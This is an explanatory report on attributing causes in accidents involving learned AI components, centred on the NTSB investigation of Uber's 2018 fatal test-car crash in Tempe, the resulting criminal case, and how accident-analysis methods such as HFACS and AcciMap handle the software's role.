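# Investigating and attributing causes in incidents where AI contributed

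## What an accident investigation tries to establish, and why learned components complicate it

Accident investigators try to find out what happened and why. They have done this for generations in aviation and on the railways. In recent years they have also had to investigate accidents involving systems that use machine learning, such as cars whose software detects pedestrians, hospital programs that rank patients by risk, and AI agents that carry out tasks through a browser. Each of these systems has a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. When a learned component is involved in an accident, investigators have to work out what it contributed and what the operators, designers, managers and regulators contributed.

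### Three inquiries into one event

A fatal crash can set off a safety investigation, a civil lawsuit and a criminal prosecution, all about the same few seconds.

A safety investigation aims to prevent the same kind of accident from happening again. *Annex 13* (2020), the international standard for civil aviation from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents in the air, on roads and railways, at sea and in pipelines. Under the rules of the NTSB (2022), its investigators establish the facts, and the agency then determines "one or more probable causes" and issues safety recommendations. The proceedings have no opposing sides and no courtroom burden of proof. According to NTSB's *Post Accident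 Guidance* (2024), the agency's five members vote on the probable cause.

A civil lawsuit determines whether someone must compensate the victim. The claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct or product more likely than not caused the harm. A criminal prosecution determines whether a person or company committed an offence, and the prosecution must prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Both kinds of court also ask whether the link between act and harm was close enough to justify liability. Lawyers call this "proximate cause", which is different from the NTSB's "probable cause". A later act by someone else can break the link, but as a rule only if the act is highly culpable, which usually means intentional and sometimes reckless. Negligence is not enough, so a driver's carelessness would not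 by itself release a manufacturer from liability.

American law separates the inquiries. The U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB report from use in a civil action for damages over the accident it covers. Mondaq's *Federal court strikes NTSB report and expert opinion that relied on it* describes Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology, in which a federal district court struck the report even though one side argued that it had relied only on factual findings. If the event turns out to be a crime, local police or the FBI lead the investigation, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The NTSB could therefore name a driver's inattention as a probable cause and a jury could acquit the same driver, without either being mistaken.

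The NTSB can admit companies whose products were involved in an accident as "parties" that help with the fact-finding, though it excludes their lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. When software is involved, this gives investigators access to engineers who can read a proprietary log, but it also makes them depend on a company with a stake in the findings. The agency takes on only about 60 accidents a year outside aviation, across road, rail, sea and pipelines combined, so most crashes are never investigated this way.

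### Finding causes, and choosing among them

Investigators usually use the counterfactual test, in which they ask whether the harm would still have happened if one factor were removed and the rest stayed the same. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. It has well-known faults, and the example of a dead flower bed illustrates the main ones.

*Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of a gardener who fails to water flowers while their owner is on holiday, and the flowers die. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, so the gardener's omission passes the counterfactual test. But they would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so her omission passes too, as do the dry weather and the owner's decision to go away. The test picks out every condition on which the outcome depended, with no natural limit on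 their number.

Suppose the water company had also cut off the supply that week. The flowers would have died even if the gardener had come, because the tap was dry, and even if the tap had worked, because nobody was there to turn it on. Each failure was enough to kill the flowers, so neither was necessary, and by this test neither was a cause. The same problem arises when a driver never touches the brake in a car whose brakes would not have worked.

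When two people light separate fires that merge and destroy a house, courts hold both liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Legal theorists have proposed counting a factor as a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm, even if another set would also have sufficed. Each fire meets this test. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two people each fail to do something they should have done, and either failure would have been enough to cause the harm, the law mostly holds neither liable. This is a problem for accidents with automated systems, which often consist of omissions by both people and machines.

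Which of the many causes deserves to be called "the" cause depends on why someone is asking. Suppose flowers die because nobody watered them. Someone looking for a person to blame picks the gardener, who was supposed to water them, and ignores the Queen, who also didn't water them but had no duty to. The owner, planning next summer's holiday, agrees on every fact but may care more that the whole bed depended on one person's memory, and buy a timer for the hose.

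Even a well-chosen counterfactual is hard to prove, because nobody can observe what did not happen. In an old legal example, a sailor drowns beside a tug that has no life preserver on board. If there had been one, someone would still have had to think of it, throw it in time, and throw it near enough for him to reach. It is similarly hard to prove that an attentive driver would have stopped, or that a better detection system would have detected the victim. For the detection system, someone must also specify what "better" means. The comparison could be with a perfect system, a competitor's, or last month's version of the same software, and the answer may change with the choice.

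Safety investigators use terms that avoid some of this difficulty. ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. An investigator can therefore name a contributing factor without proving that the accident would otherwise not have happened. The NTSB uses "probable cause" for its formal statement of the main cause or causes, and "contributing factor" for something that helped cause the accident or made it worse but is not named as a main cause.

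People in aviation still disagree about whether accident reports should name a "cause". ICAO's *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008) records a split among governments. Several wanted to replace the word with "contributing factors". Others answered that prevention needs an established cause, that their own laws required one, and that if the official body named none, other people would supply their own. ICAO kept both terms. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, still objects. Its *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that the press often reads only the paragraph headed "causes", and that this paragraph makes an accident look like a few easily avoided errors. Pilots have an obvious interest, since such paragraphs often name them, but several countries, including Australia, Brazil and New Zealand, also do without the word.

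An idea from the psychologist James Reason underlies the dispute. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, compares a hazardous system's defences (alarms, trained staff, procedures) to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A single hole seldom causes harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through them all.

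Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers introduce earlier, sometimes years earlier and sometimes through decisions that were reasonable at the time. Examples include an understaffed shift and an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason argued for looking at latent conditions because active failures are hard to foresee, whereas an organisation can find and fix a latent condition before anyone gets hurt. Analysts have since built his layers into several formal methods.

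### What a learned component changes

If a conventional program brakes whenever an object comes within twenty metres, an engineer can find the line of code responsible. A learned pedestrian detector has no such line, and no single one of its numerical settings represents a pedestrian. Its makers collect a very large number of images and label what is in them. A training procedure then adjusts the settings, often many millions of them, a little at a time, until the program's outputs match the labels more closely.

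The finished system's behavior depends partly on its training data. If the images contain few wheelchair users at dusk, the detector may handle them badly, even though nobody decided that it should. The behavior also depends on the training objective, the score that training is meant to improve, which sets how heavily a missed person counts relative to a false alarm. The surrounding code, much of it written by hand, determines whether the system acts on the detector's output. The makers also set operating limits, which are the speeds, roads and weather for which they consider the system fit. Their test results are a poor guide to its behavior outside those limits.

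A car with a learned detector can cause harm even when nothing malfunctions. Suppose the detector gives a wheelchair user at dusk a score of 40 out of 100 for "person", and the surrounding code brakes only above 50, so the car doesn't brake. The camera worked, the computer kept time and the code met its specification. The fault log is empty because fault checks cover problems such as a dead sensor or a late message. No onboard check compares the detector's output with who was actually in the road, because if the car had that information, it could have used it to brake.

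Automatic monitoring has gaps in other fields too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Cloud services are very different from cars, and the figure covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

"The AI failed" is a fair description of the wheelchair crash, but it adds almost nothing to the fact that the car did not brake. An explanation would have to identify why, such as a gap in the training images, an engineer's decision to set the threshold at 50 to stop the car braking for shadows, or a manager's approval of driving at dusk. All three could pass the counterfactual test at once, and each leads to a different person and a different repair. The repairs also carry risks. A threshold of 35 would have saved this person, but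 it might also make the car brake hard for shadows with a lorry close behind.

The miss also fits Reason's scheme badly. It happens at the last moment, where an investigator would look for an active failure, but no person commits it. It results from decisions designers made months earlier. In that respect it is a latent condition, and every car running the same version of the software shares it.

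To explain an incident, not just describe it, investigators need records that ordinary wreckage does not supply. These include the exact model version and the inputs it received, which would let investigators run the same inputs through the same model to see whether the behaviour recurs. Sidhu and colleagues argue for preserving organisational records as well, including design changes after release, documented safeguards and the channels people used to approve decisions or raise concerns. They also find that regulators and databases disagree on what counts as an "AI incident".

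### Who is driving

Most of the well-documented cases involve cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of a standard first issued in 2014, defines the six levels the industry uses to describe how work is divided between human and machine.

| Level | What the system does | Who is driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | The human |
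| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The human |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The human, who must supervise throughout |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions, but may signal the human to take over | The system, until it signals |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions, with no need for a human to take over | The system |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | The system |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 (partial automation), the person is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, according to the plain-language chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, and the person is not driving even when sitting in the driver's seat. A test car can blur the boundary because a company may put a developmental ADS on the road with an employee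 on board to supervise it.

Anyone who supervises a machine that usually works is prone to automation complacency, a decline in attention over time. If an automated driving system needs the driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles, a commuter who drives 40 miles a day would go 250 working days, about a year, between interventions. Each uneventful day makes watching seem less necessary. Improving the system so that it needs half as many interventions would extend the gap to 500 working days.

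The machine's reliability helped to produce the driver's lapse, so the lapse and the machine's error are not independent causes. An investigator who stops at "the driver was not watching" has found an active failure. There is also a latent condition behind it if the designers could have predicted the lapse and had ways to detect a wandering gaze or to limit where the system would run.

### What to ask of each accident

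Four questions apply to any accident of this kind, whether it involves a car, a hospital program or an AI agent.

- What happened, and in what order? For a car, part of the answer usually sits in the event data recorder, a device that stores figures such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. It was not built to show what the software took an object to be, and for that investigators need the system's own logs.
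- What did the learned component contribute? That means finding its output at each moment, what the surrounding code did with that output, and whether a different output would have come early enough to matter.
- Who could have changed the outcome? The driver may have had two seconds, the engineers and managers months, and a regulator years. For the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car struck a pedestrian, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the limits of the ADS, the oversight of the safety driver, the company's safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing.
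- What evidence was missing? A company may never have recorded the relevant data, or may have overwritten or withheld it. Where that has happened, a finding about the learned component may be only an inference from how the car moved.

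## Tempe, 2018: the official investigation of Uber's fatal test-car crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system it was still developing. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. She looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

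The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and academics have since re-analysed the crash with formal accident methods. The investigators had better records than most crashes leave. Uber supplied the driving system's logs, along with video of the road and of the driver's seat. Volvo's control modules separately recorded the car's speed and motion, and the investigators confirmed that the two sets of data agreed. Only Uber's logs recorded how the software classified Herzberg, so the investigators could not check those classifications in this way. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division was in the group that examined the automation, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

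### The last 5.6 seconds

The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software combined their readings to detect objects and label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where each object would go. The table below condenses the data the NTSB published.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
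| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
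| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. The goal depended on the label, so a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of following that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as if it had just appeared. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

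Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the sensors had followed her for 1.4 seconds, but the software had changed its label for her twice and had no tracking history to work from. Over the next second and a half, it predicted either that she would stand still or that she would travel alongside the car in the next lane, neither of which would put her in front of it. At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software took her for a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, the car no longer had room to steer around her.

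At that point, 1.2 seconds before impact, the software began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it withheld braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It alerted Vasquez only at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact, when it also produced a plan to slow down gradually. The data do not show whether that slowdown began before she turned the wheel. Most of the speed the car had lost by then was from slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not from reacting to Herzberg.

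### Why the software never labelled her a pedestrian

The NTSB says the system never labelled the victim a pedestrian because she crossed where there was no crosswalk, and Uber's design did not allow for jaywalking. This is a better explanation for the wrong path prediction than for the wrong label. According to the same report, the system could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks. It did not assign them the goal of crossing the road, but it could predict a crossing from their observed movement as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

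The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the NTSB adds only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The bicycle she was pushing may have caused this failure, but the published data can't show whether it did, because they include only the label the software chose at each moment and not the scores of the labels it rejected. "Pedestrian" may have been a close second throughout or never a candidate. The first label is also slightly uncertain, because the NTSB's earlier factual report gives it as "vehicle", from the radar, in a table but as "other" in the text.

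The agency does not say which parts of the software Uber had trained and which its engineers had written by hand. Labelling objects from sensor data is usually the job of a learned component. The software handled history, goals and braking with explicit rules, some with fixed numbers, that look like engineers' choices. If so, the learned component detected Herzberg at a distance of about 350 feet but gave her a series of wrong labels. The hand-written rules made these label changes dangerous, because each one erased the evidence that she was moving.

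Discarding the history cannot be the whole explanation, however. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the history built up, yet the software kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. During that second, the assumption that bicycles follow lanes seems to have outweighed her movement across the road.

Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported meeting jaywalkers. Operator training included motorised dummies that moved out in front of the car. But Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing as Herzberg did.

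### The rules for braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Because of the second limit, on what engineers call jerk, the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum the software allowed. The tyres and road could have delivered more than that maximum, since Tempe police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s².

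In an emergency, the software first withheld braking for one second. If braking within both limits could still prevent the collision, it then braked to the maximum. If not, it sounded the alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might have made the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. That is a real danger on a public road, and the agency accepted that a delay could be technically reasonable in a developmental system. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Together, they left the operator as the only protection in the situations the software was least able to handle.

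Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

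### What earlier braking would have done

We can estimate the effect of different braking rules from the recorded speeds. The calculations here are this report's, not the NTSB's. They assume that the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) when the software detected the emergency, and that Herzberg was 22 metres away, roughly the distance the car covered in the remaining 1.2 seconds. They also assume that braking starts at once and that she is at the same spot when the car arrives. If a car starts at speed *v₀* and brakes with constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*, its final speed *v* is given by *v*² = *v₀*² − 2*ad*.

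| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 7 m/s² immediately | Hits her at about 18 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | Hits her at about 35 mph |
| 0.92 g immediately | Stops after 20.7 metres, just over a metre short |

The actual impact was at 39 mph. Removing the delay and allowing the car to brake for an unavoidable crash, while keeping both of Uber's limits, would have reduced that by only about 4 mph, because the car would have reached Herzberg before its brakes reached the permitted maximum. Lifting the jerk limit as well would have cut the impact speed to 18 mph and its energy to about a fifth of the actual impact's. The car would have stopped in time only if it had also used all the available grip, and then with almost no margin. A brake lag of a tenth of a second would have led to an impact at about 7 mph.

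The assumption about Herzberg's position makes the results somewhat pessimistic. A car braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later than the real one, and at a normal walking pace she would have gone about half a metre further in that time. The damage to the Volvo was slightly towards the side she was walking to, so half a metre might have mattered.

By the counterfactual test, neither the one-second delay nor the rule against braking only to soften a crash made much difference to the braking on its own, but together they prevented any emergency braking. Without the delay, the software would still have calculated that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, so it still would not have braked hard. The only gain would have been an alert a second earlier. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed braking to soften a crash, the brakes would have come on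 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to do much.

None of these rules would have mattered if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly. It labelled her a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 48 metres away. If it had kept that wrong label but predicted that the bicycle would cross the road, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres while braking within both of Uber's limits. The delay would not have applied, because the situation would not have met Uber's definition of an emergency. An investigator who varies the braking rules may conclude that the software recognised the danger too late for them to help much, but varying the path prediction shows that the crash was avoidable with the brakes as Uber had configured them.

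The two companies ran their own simulations and got more favourable results. Volvo modelled its factory system against 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which favours its product, and it specified the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also ran physical tests, driving a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle under the same conditions. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

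Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. The newer version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at 88 metres, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This shows that the sensors had captured enough to save her. It does not show which fault mattered, because Uber had spent six months revising the software with this crash in mind and had changed several things together, including how it used an object's tracking history, the goals it assigned to pedestrians and the braking rules. The NTSB does not describe any replay of the data through the version in use that night, which could have shown whether the software would produce the same labels again.

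### The probable cause and the contributing factors

The agency's three sitting members agreed unanimously on the probable cause. It was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB then named the contributing factors in this order:

1. Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of its operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the agency attributed to an inadequate safety culture.
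2. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
3. The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

The evidence that Vasquez was distracted was strong. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

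The investigators found that Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 people but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its test cars had originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note the system's errors. About five months before the crash, Uber cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, kept two, according to Fortune (2019). A camera faced the driver's seat, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings they did watch showed 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and they dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the recordings of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

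Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment, and the car's headlights would have been visible to her when she started to cross. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, 380 feet away. The median also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath leading to where she crossed. The city replaced the brickwork with rocks after the crash. The agency recorded this but did not count the brickwork as a factor.

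Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested self-driving cars with a person in the car. The state did not require Uber to submit an application or safety statement, and Uber submitted neither.

This list omits the software, although it appears among the agency's 19 findings. One finding is that Uber did not adequately manage the risk of its system's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Others state that Uber increased the risk of testing on public roads by barring the system from braking in an unavoidable crash and by switching off Volvo's systems. The statement of causes covers all of this only in its phrase about risk assessment. It also omits the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), although the findings describe NHTSA's system of voluntary safety reports as inadequate and two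 of the six recommendations are addressed to it.

### Whether the operator belongs first

Vasquez had time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from Herzberg, with nothing blocking the view. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much better lit than it looks in the widely seen dashboard video, where Herzberg emerges from darkness only two seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet. The officer had an easier task than Vasquez, driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, but 637 feet is more than two and a half times the distance at which Vasquez needed to see Herzberg.

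The agency also had a reason for treating the software's errors differently from hers. A developmental system is bound to fail sometimes, and companies test it to find out how. The danger to the public depends on what can keep such a failure from causing a collision. In Uber's design the last safeguard was the operator, who was there to catch errors like the wrong label, and her inattention removed that safeguard. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to the people who had removed the other safeguards.

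The NTSB's own account of attention also weakens its case for ranking the operator first among the causes. It found that her distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, and it described people as consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls the split between probable cause and contributing factors "highly surprising" for an agency that accepts those premises. If distraction is the expected result of putting one person alone in a car that nearly always drives itself, Uber had a better opportunity than she did to prevent it.

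The timing of the television show complicates both positions. The stream started at 9:16 p.m., and the car reached a public road at about 9:19. The show was already playing when the drive began, so her attention did not gradually fade during an uneventful drive. This makes her conduct look like a deliberate breach of a rule she knew. But she had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and complacency can build up over months as well as minutes. If she had made a habit of watching shows during drives, Uber's camera would have recorded it.

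An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and so, on the evidence above, would Volvo's emergency braking or a correct path prediction, so the counterfactual test cannot rank these causes. The ranking therefore reflects a judgement about which cause was most important, and the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the crash differently from the statement he voted for. He called it the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. At the start of the same meeting, he described the actions of both the driving system and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The recommendations fit his description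 better than the formal statement does. They went to NHTSA, Arizona, the association of state motor-vehicle administrators and Uber, and were about reviewing test plans and managing risk.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a general explanation for why the nearest person ends up at the top of such lists. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb moral and legal blame in the same way, which protects the technology and the people behind it. A moral crumple zone exists where responsibility falls on someone who had only limited control. Her first historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early press reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct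 indicator of the water level, and the gauge the operators relied on misled them.

Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, though it fits the concept only in part. Vasquez could see the road through the windscreen and could take control at any moment by touching the brake, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were short of information. But her control was limited. She did not choose to work alone, had no say in the braking rules, and got no warning during the second in which the software had detected the emergency but took no action. The NTSB did not shield Uber either, since it criticised the company at length, including in the sentence right after the one that named her. Elish's argument is more persuasive about what happened in the criminal courts.

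### The criminal cases

The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, passed the case to Yavapai County because the office had worked with Uber before, on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, but she concluded that the video probably did not show accurately what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County, which still had to decide whether to charge Vasquez.

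Prosecutors charged the test operator with negligent homicide in September 2020, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to Scripps News. It is not entirely clear that she was the driver. The NTSB judged that Uber intended its system for Level 4 automation, at which the system is the driver, but Uber's test procedures required her to supervise throughout. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt (2019) told a Senate committee that it may not be immediately clear whether the computer, the human, or both are controlling a test vehicle.

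The case ended without a jury verdict on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. Negligent homicide requires proof that the defendant caused a death, while endangerment requires only that she exposed someone to a serious risk. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. The plea and the settlement therefore left no court finding on whether Vasquez's inattention or Uber's decisions had caused Herzberg's death.

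## The Tempe crash analysed with eight accident methods

An accident-analysis method is a set procedure for finding an accident's causes and showing how they relate. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight such methods to the Tempe crash. They had to recommend a method for a government-funded trial of road accident investigation in Britain. The country had permanent investigation bodies for aviation, shipping and railways but none for roads, where about 1,700 people died each year. The researchers picked Tempe because the method had to work for automated cars as well as ordinary ones.

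### How the methods scored

The researchers analysed the crash with each method and then compared the methods on four sets of criteria.

| Criteria | What they cover | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic | Six levels, from equipment up to government policy | AcciMap and STAMP-CAST cover all six |
| Theoretical | Seven principles, such as that accidents have several causes and involve many actors | AcciMap covers six |
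| Methodological | Seven items, including reliability, validity and complexity | AcciMap and fault trees |
| Practical | Six items, including ease of use, time and training | AcciMap |

They recommended AcciMap, which produces a layered diagram of decisions and events. Their AcciMap of the Tempe crash has 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. They used it to derive 21 possible recommendations, ranging from new international standards to putting phones in the glovebox before driving.

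The authors scored the practical criteria themselves, using their expertise and their experience of the analyses they had just done. A guide for policymakers with the same title, by Stanton (2019), attributes the whole comparison to three human factors experts. The scores are therefore expert opinion, not results from a trial with working investigators. Two of the four sets of criteria, the six levels and the seven principles, also favour the winner, AcciMap, because they come from Jens Rasmussen, who devised that method in 1997. The authors concede that AcciMap's good result on the principles is perhaps unsurprising.

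### The limits of the preliminary report

The study relied on news articles and the NTSB's four-page *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* from 2018, because the final report was not yet out. According to that report, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The preliminary report does not mention that the software discarded her tracking history whenever the label changed.

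Stanton and colleagues write that the automation identified the pedestrian on its third attempt and activated the emergency brake, which did not respond because Uber's engineers had disabled it. Even the preliminary report does not support the first claim, since the last label it lists is "bicycle". The second claim confuses Volvo's disabled emergency brake with Uber's software, which detected the emergency but withheld hard braking.

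The mistake affects the 21 recommendations. One is to leave built-in safety systems switched on, but none is to change how the software recognises people, tracks them or decides to brake. Stanton argues that later details were unlikely to change the comparison of methods. That is reasonable for criteria such as training time, which hardly depend on the facts of one crash. But an account in which the car recognised the pedestrian late and had no brake is a poor test of how well the methods analyse a learned component. The discarded tracking history is a better test because it probably involves both a learned component and a hand-written rule.

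### HFACS

HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a list of categories. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation. The analyst reads the accident reports, extracts each failure and assigns it to a category on one of four levels:

- **Unsafe acts** are errors of skill, decision or perception, and violations of rules.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts** include the physical and technological environment, the condition of the people involved, and their teamwork and readiness.
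- **Unsafe supervision** includes planning unsuitable operations and failing to correct a problem.
- **Organisational influences** are the company's resources, climate and processes.

The analyst then links the levels, to show how decisions higher up made the unsafe acts more likely.

Stanton and colleagues listed twelve failures at Tempe. All three unsafe acts were human: Herzberg did not use the crosswalk, Vasquez lost awareness of the road, and she allegedly watched a television show. Stanton and colleagues classed the software's misclassification as a precondition, under "technological environment".

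The software's wrong labels are an odd fit as a precondition. A precondition should help explain someone's unsafe act, as a faulty altimeter helps explain why a pilot flew too low. The wrong labels do not explain why Vasquez looked at her phone or why Herzberg crossed where she did. The software was driving the car, so it was not part of the conditions in which someone else was driving.

An analyst could instead treat the software as an actor and call the wrong label a perceptual error. Discarding the history would then resemble a mental limitation, like a pilot's poor memory. This describes the sequence better, but it makes the rule that discarded the history look like a personal weakness, when it was a design choice that Uber's engineers changed after the crash.

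Treating the software as equipment does not help much either, since no equipment broke. The remaining option is to classify the engineers' decision to discard the history. HFACS has no category for design, so the decision would probably go under "organisational process", which could cover almost anything a company does. The standard version's four levels also leave out regulators and government, although some analysts have added categories for them.

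### AcciMap

To make an AcciMap, the analyst starts with an Actor Map, which lists everyone and everything that could have influenced the accident and arranges them by level. Rasmussen used six levels, and Stanton and colleagues added two at the top for national committees and international influences. For each actor, the analyst considers what it did or failed to do, writes each contribution in a box at the right level, and draws arrows from each box to the ones it influenced. Finally, the analyst looks for possible changes at every level.

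Boxes near the top of the Tempe diagram show the competition to release the first fully autonomous vehicle and the economic growth Arizona expected from testing. Others show the governor's encouragement, Uber's move from California after a dispute over permits, and the eight-hour shifts with one driver. Boxes lower down show the driver glancing at the road, and the software detecting an object and classifying it on the third attempt.

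The 19 "actors" include Uber, Volvo and Vasquez, but also the automated vehicle, the road, the junction, the median, the signs and the bicycle. This loose use of the word lets an analyst include the software without deciding whether it acts the way a person does.

The analyst can easily add the discarded history by drawing a box for it. Arrows would lead to this box from the changing labels and from the engineers' design of the system, and another would lead from it to the wrong path prediction. This would connect the learned component to a human decision, which the HFACS table does not do.

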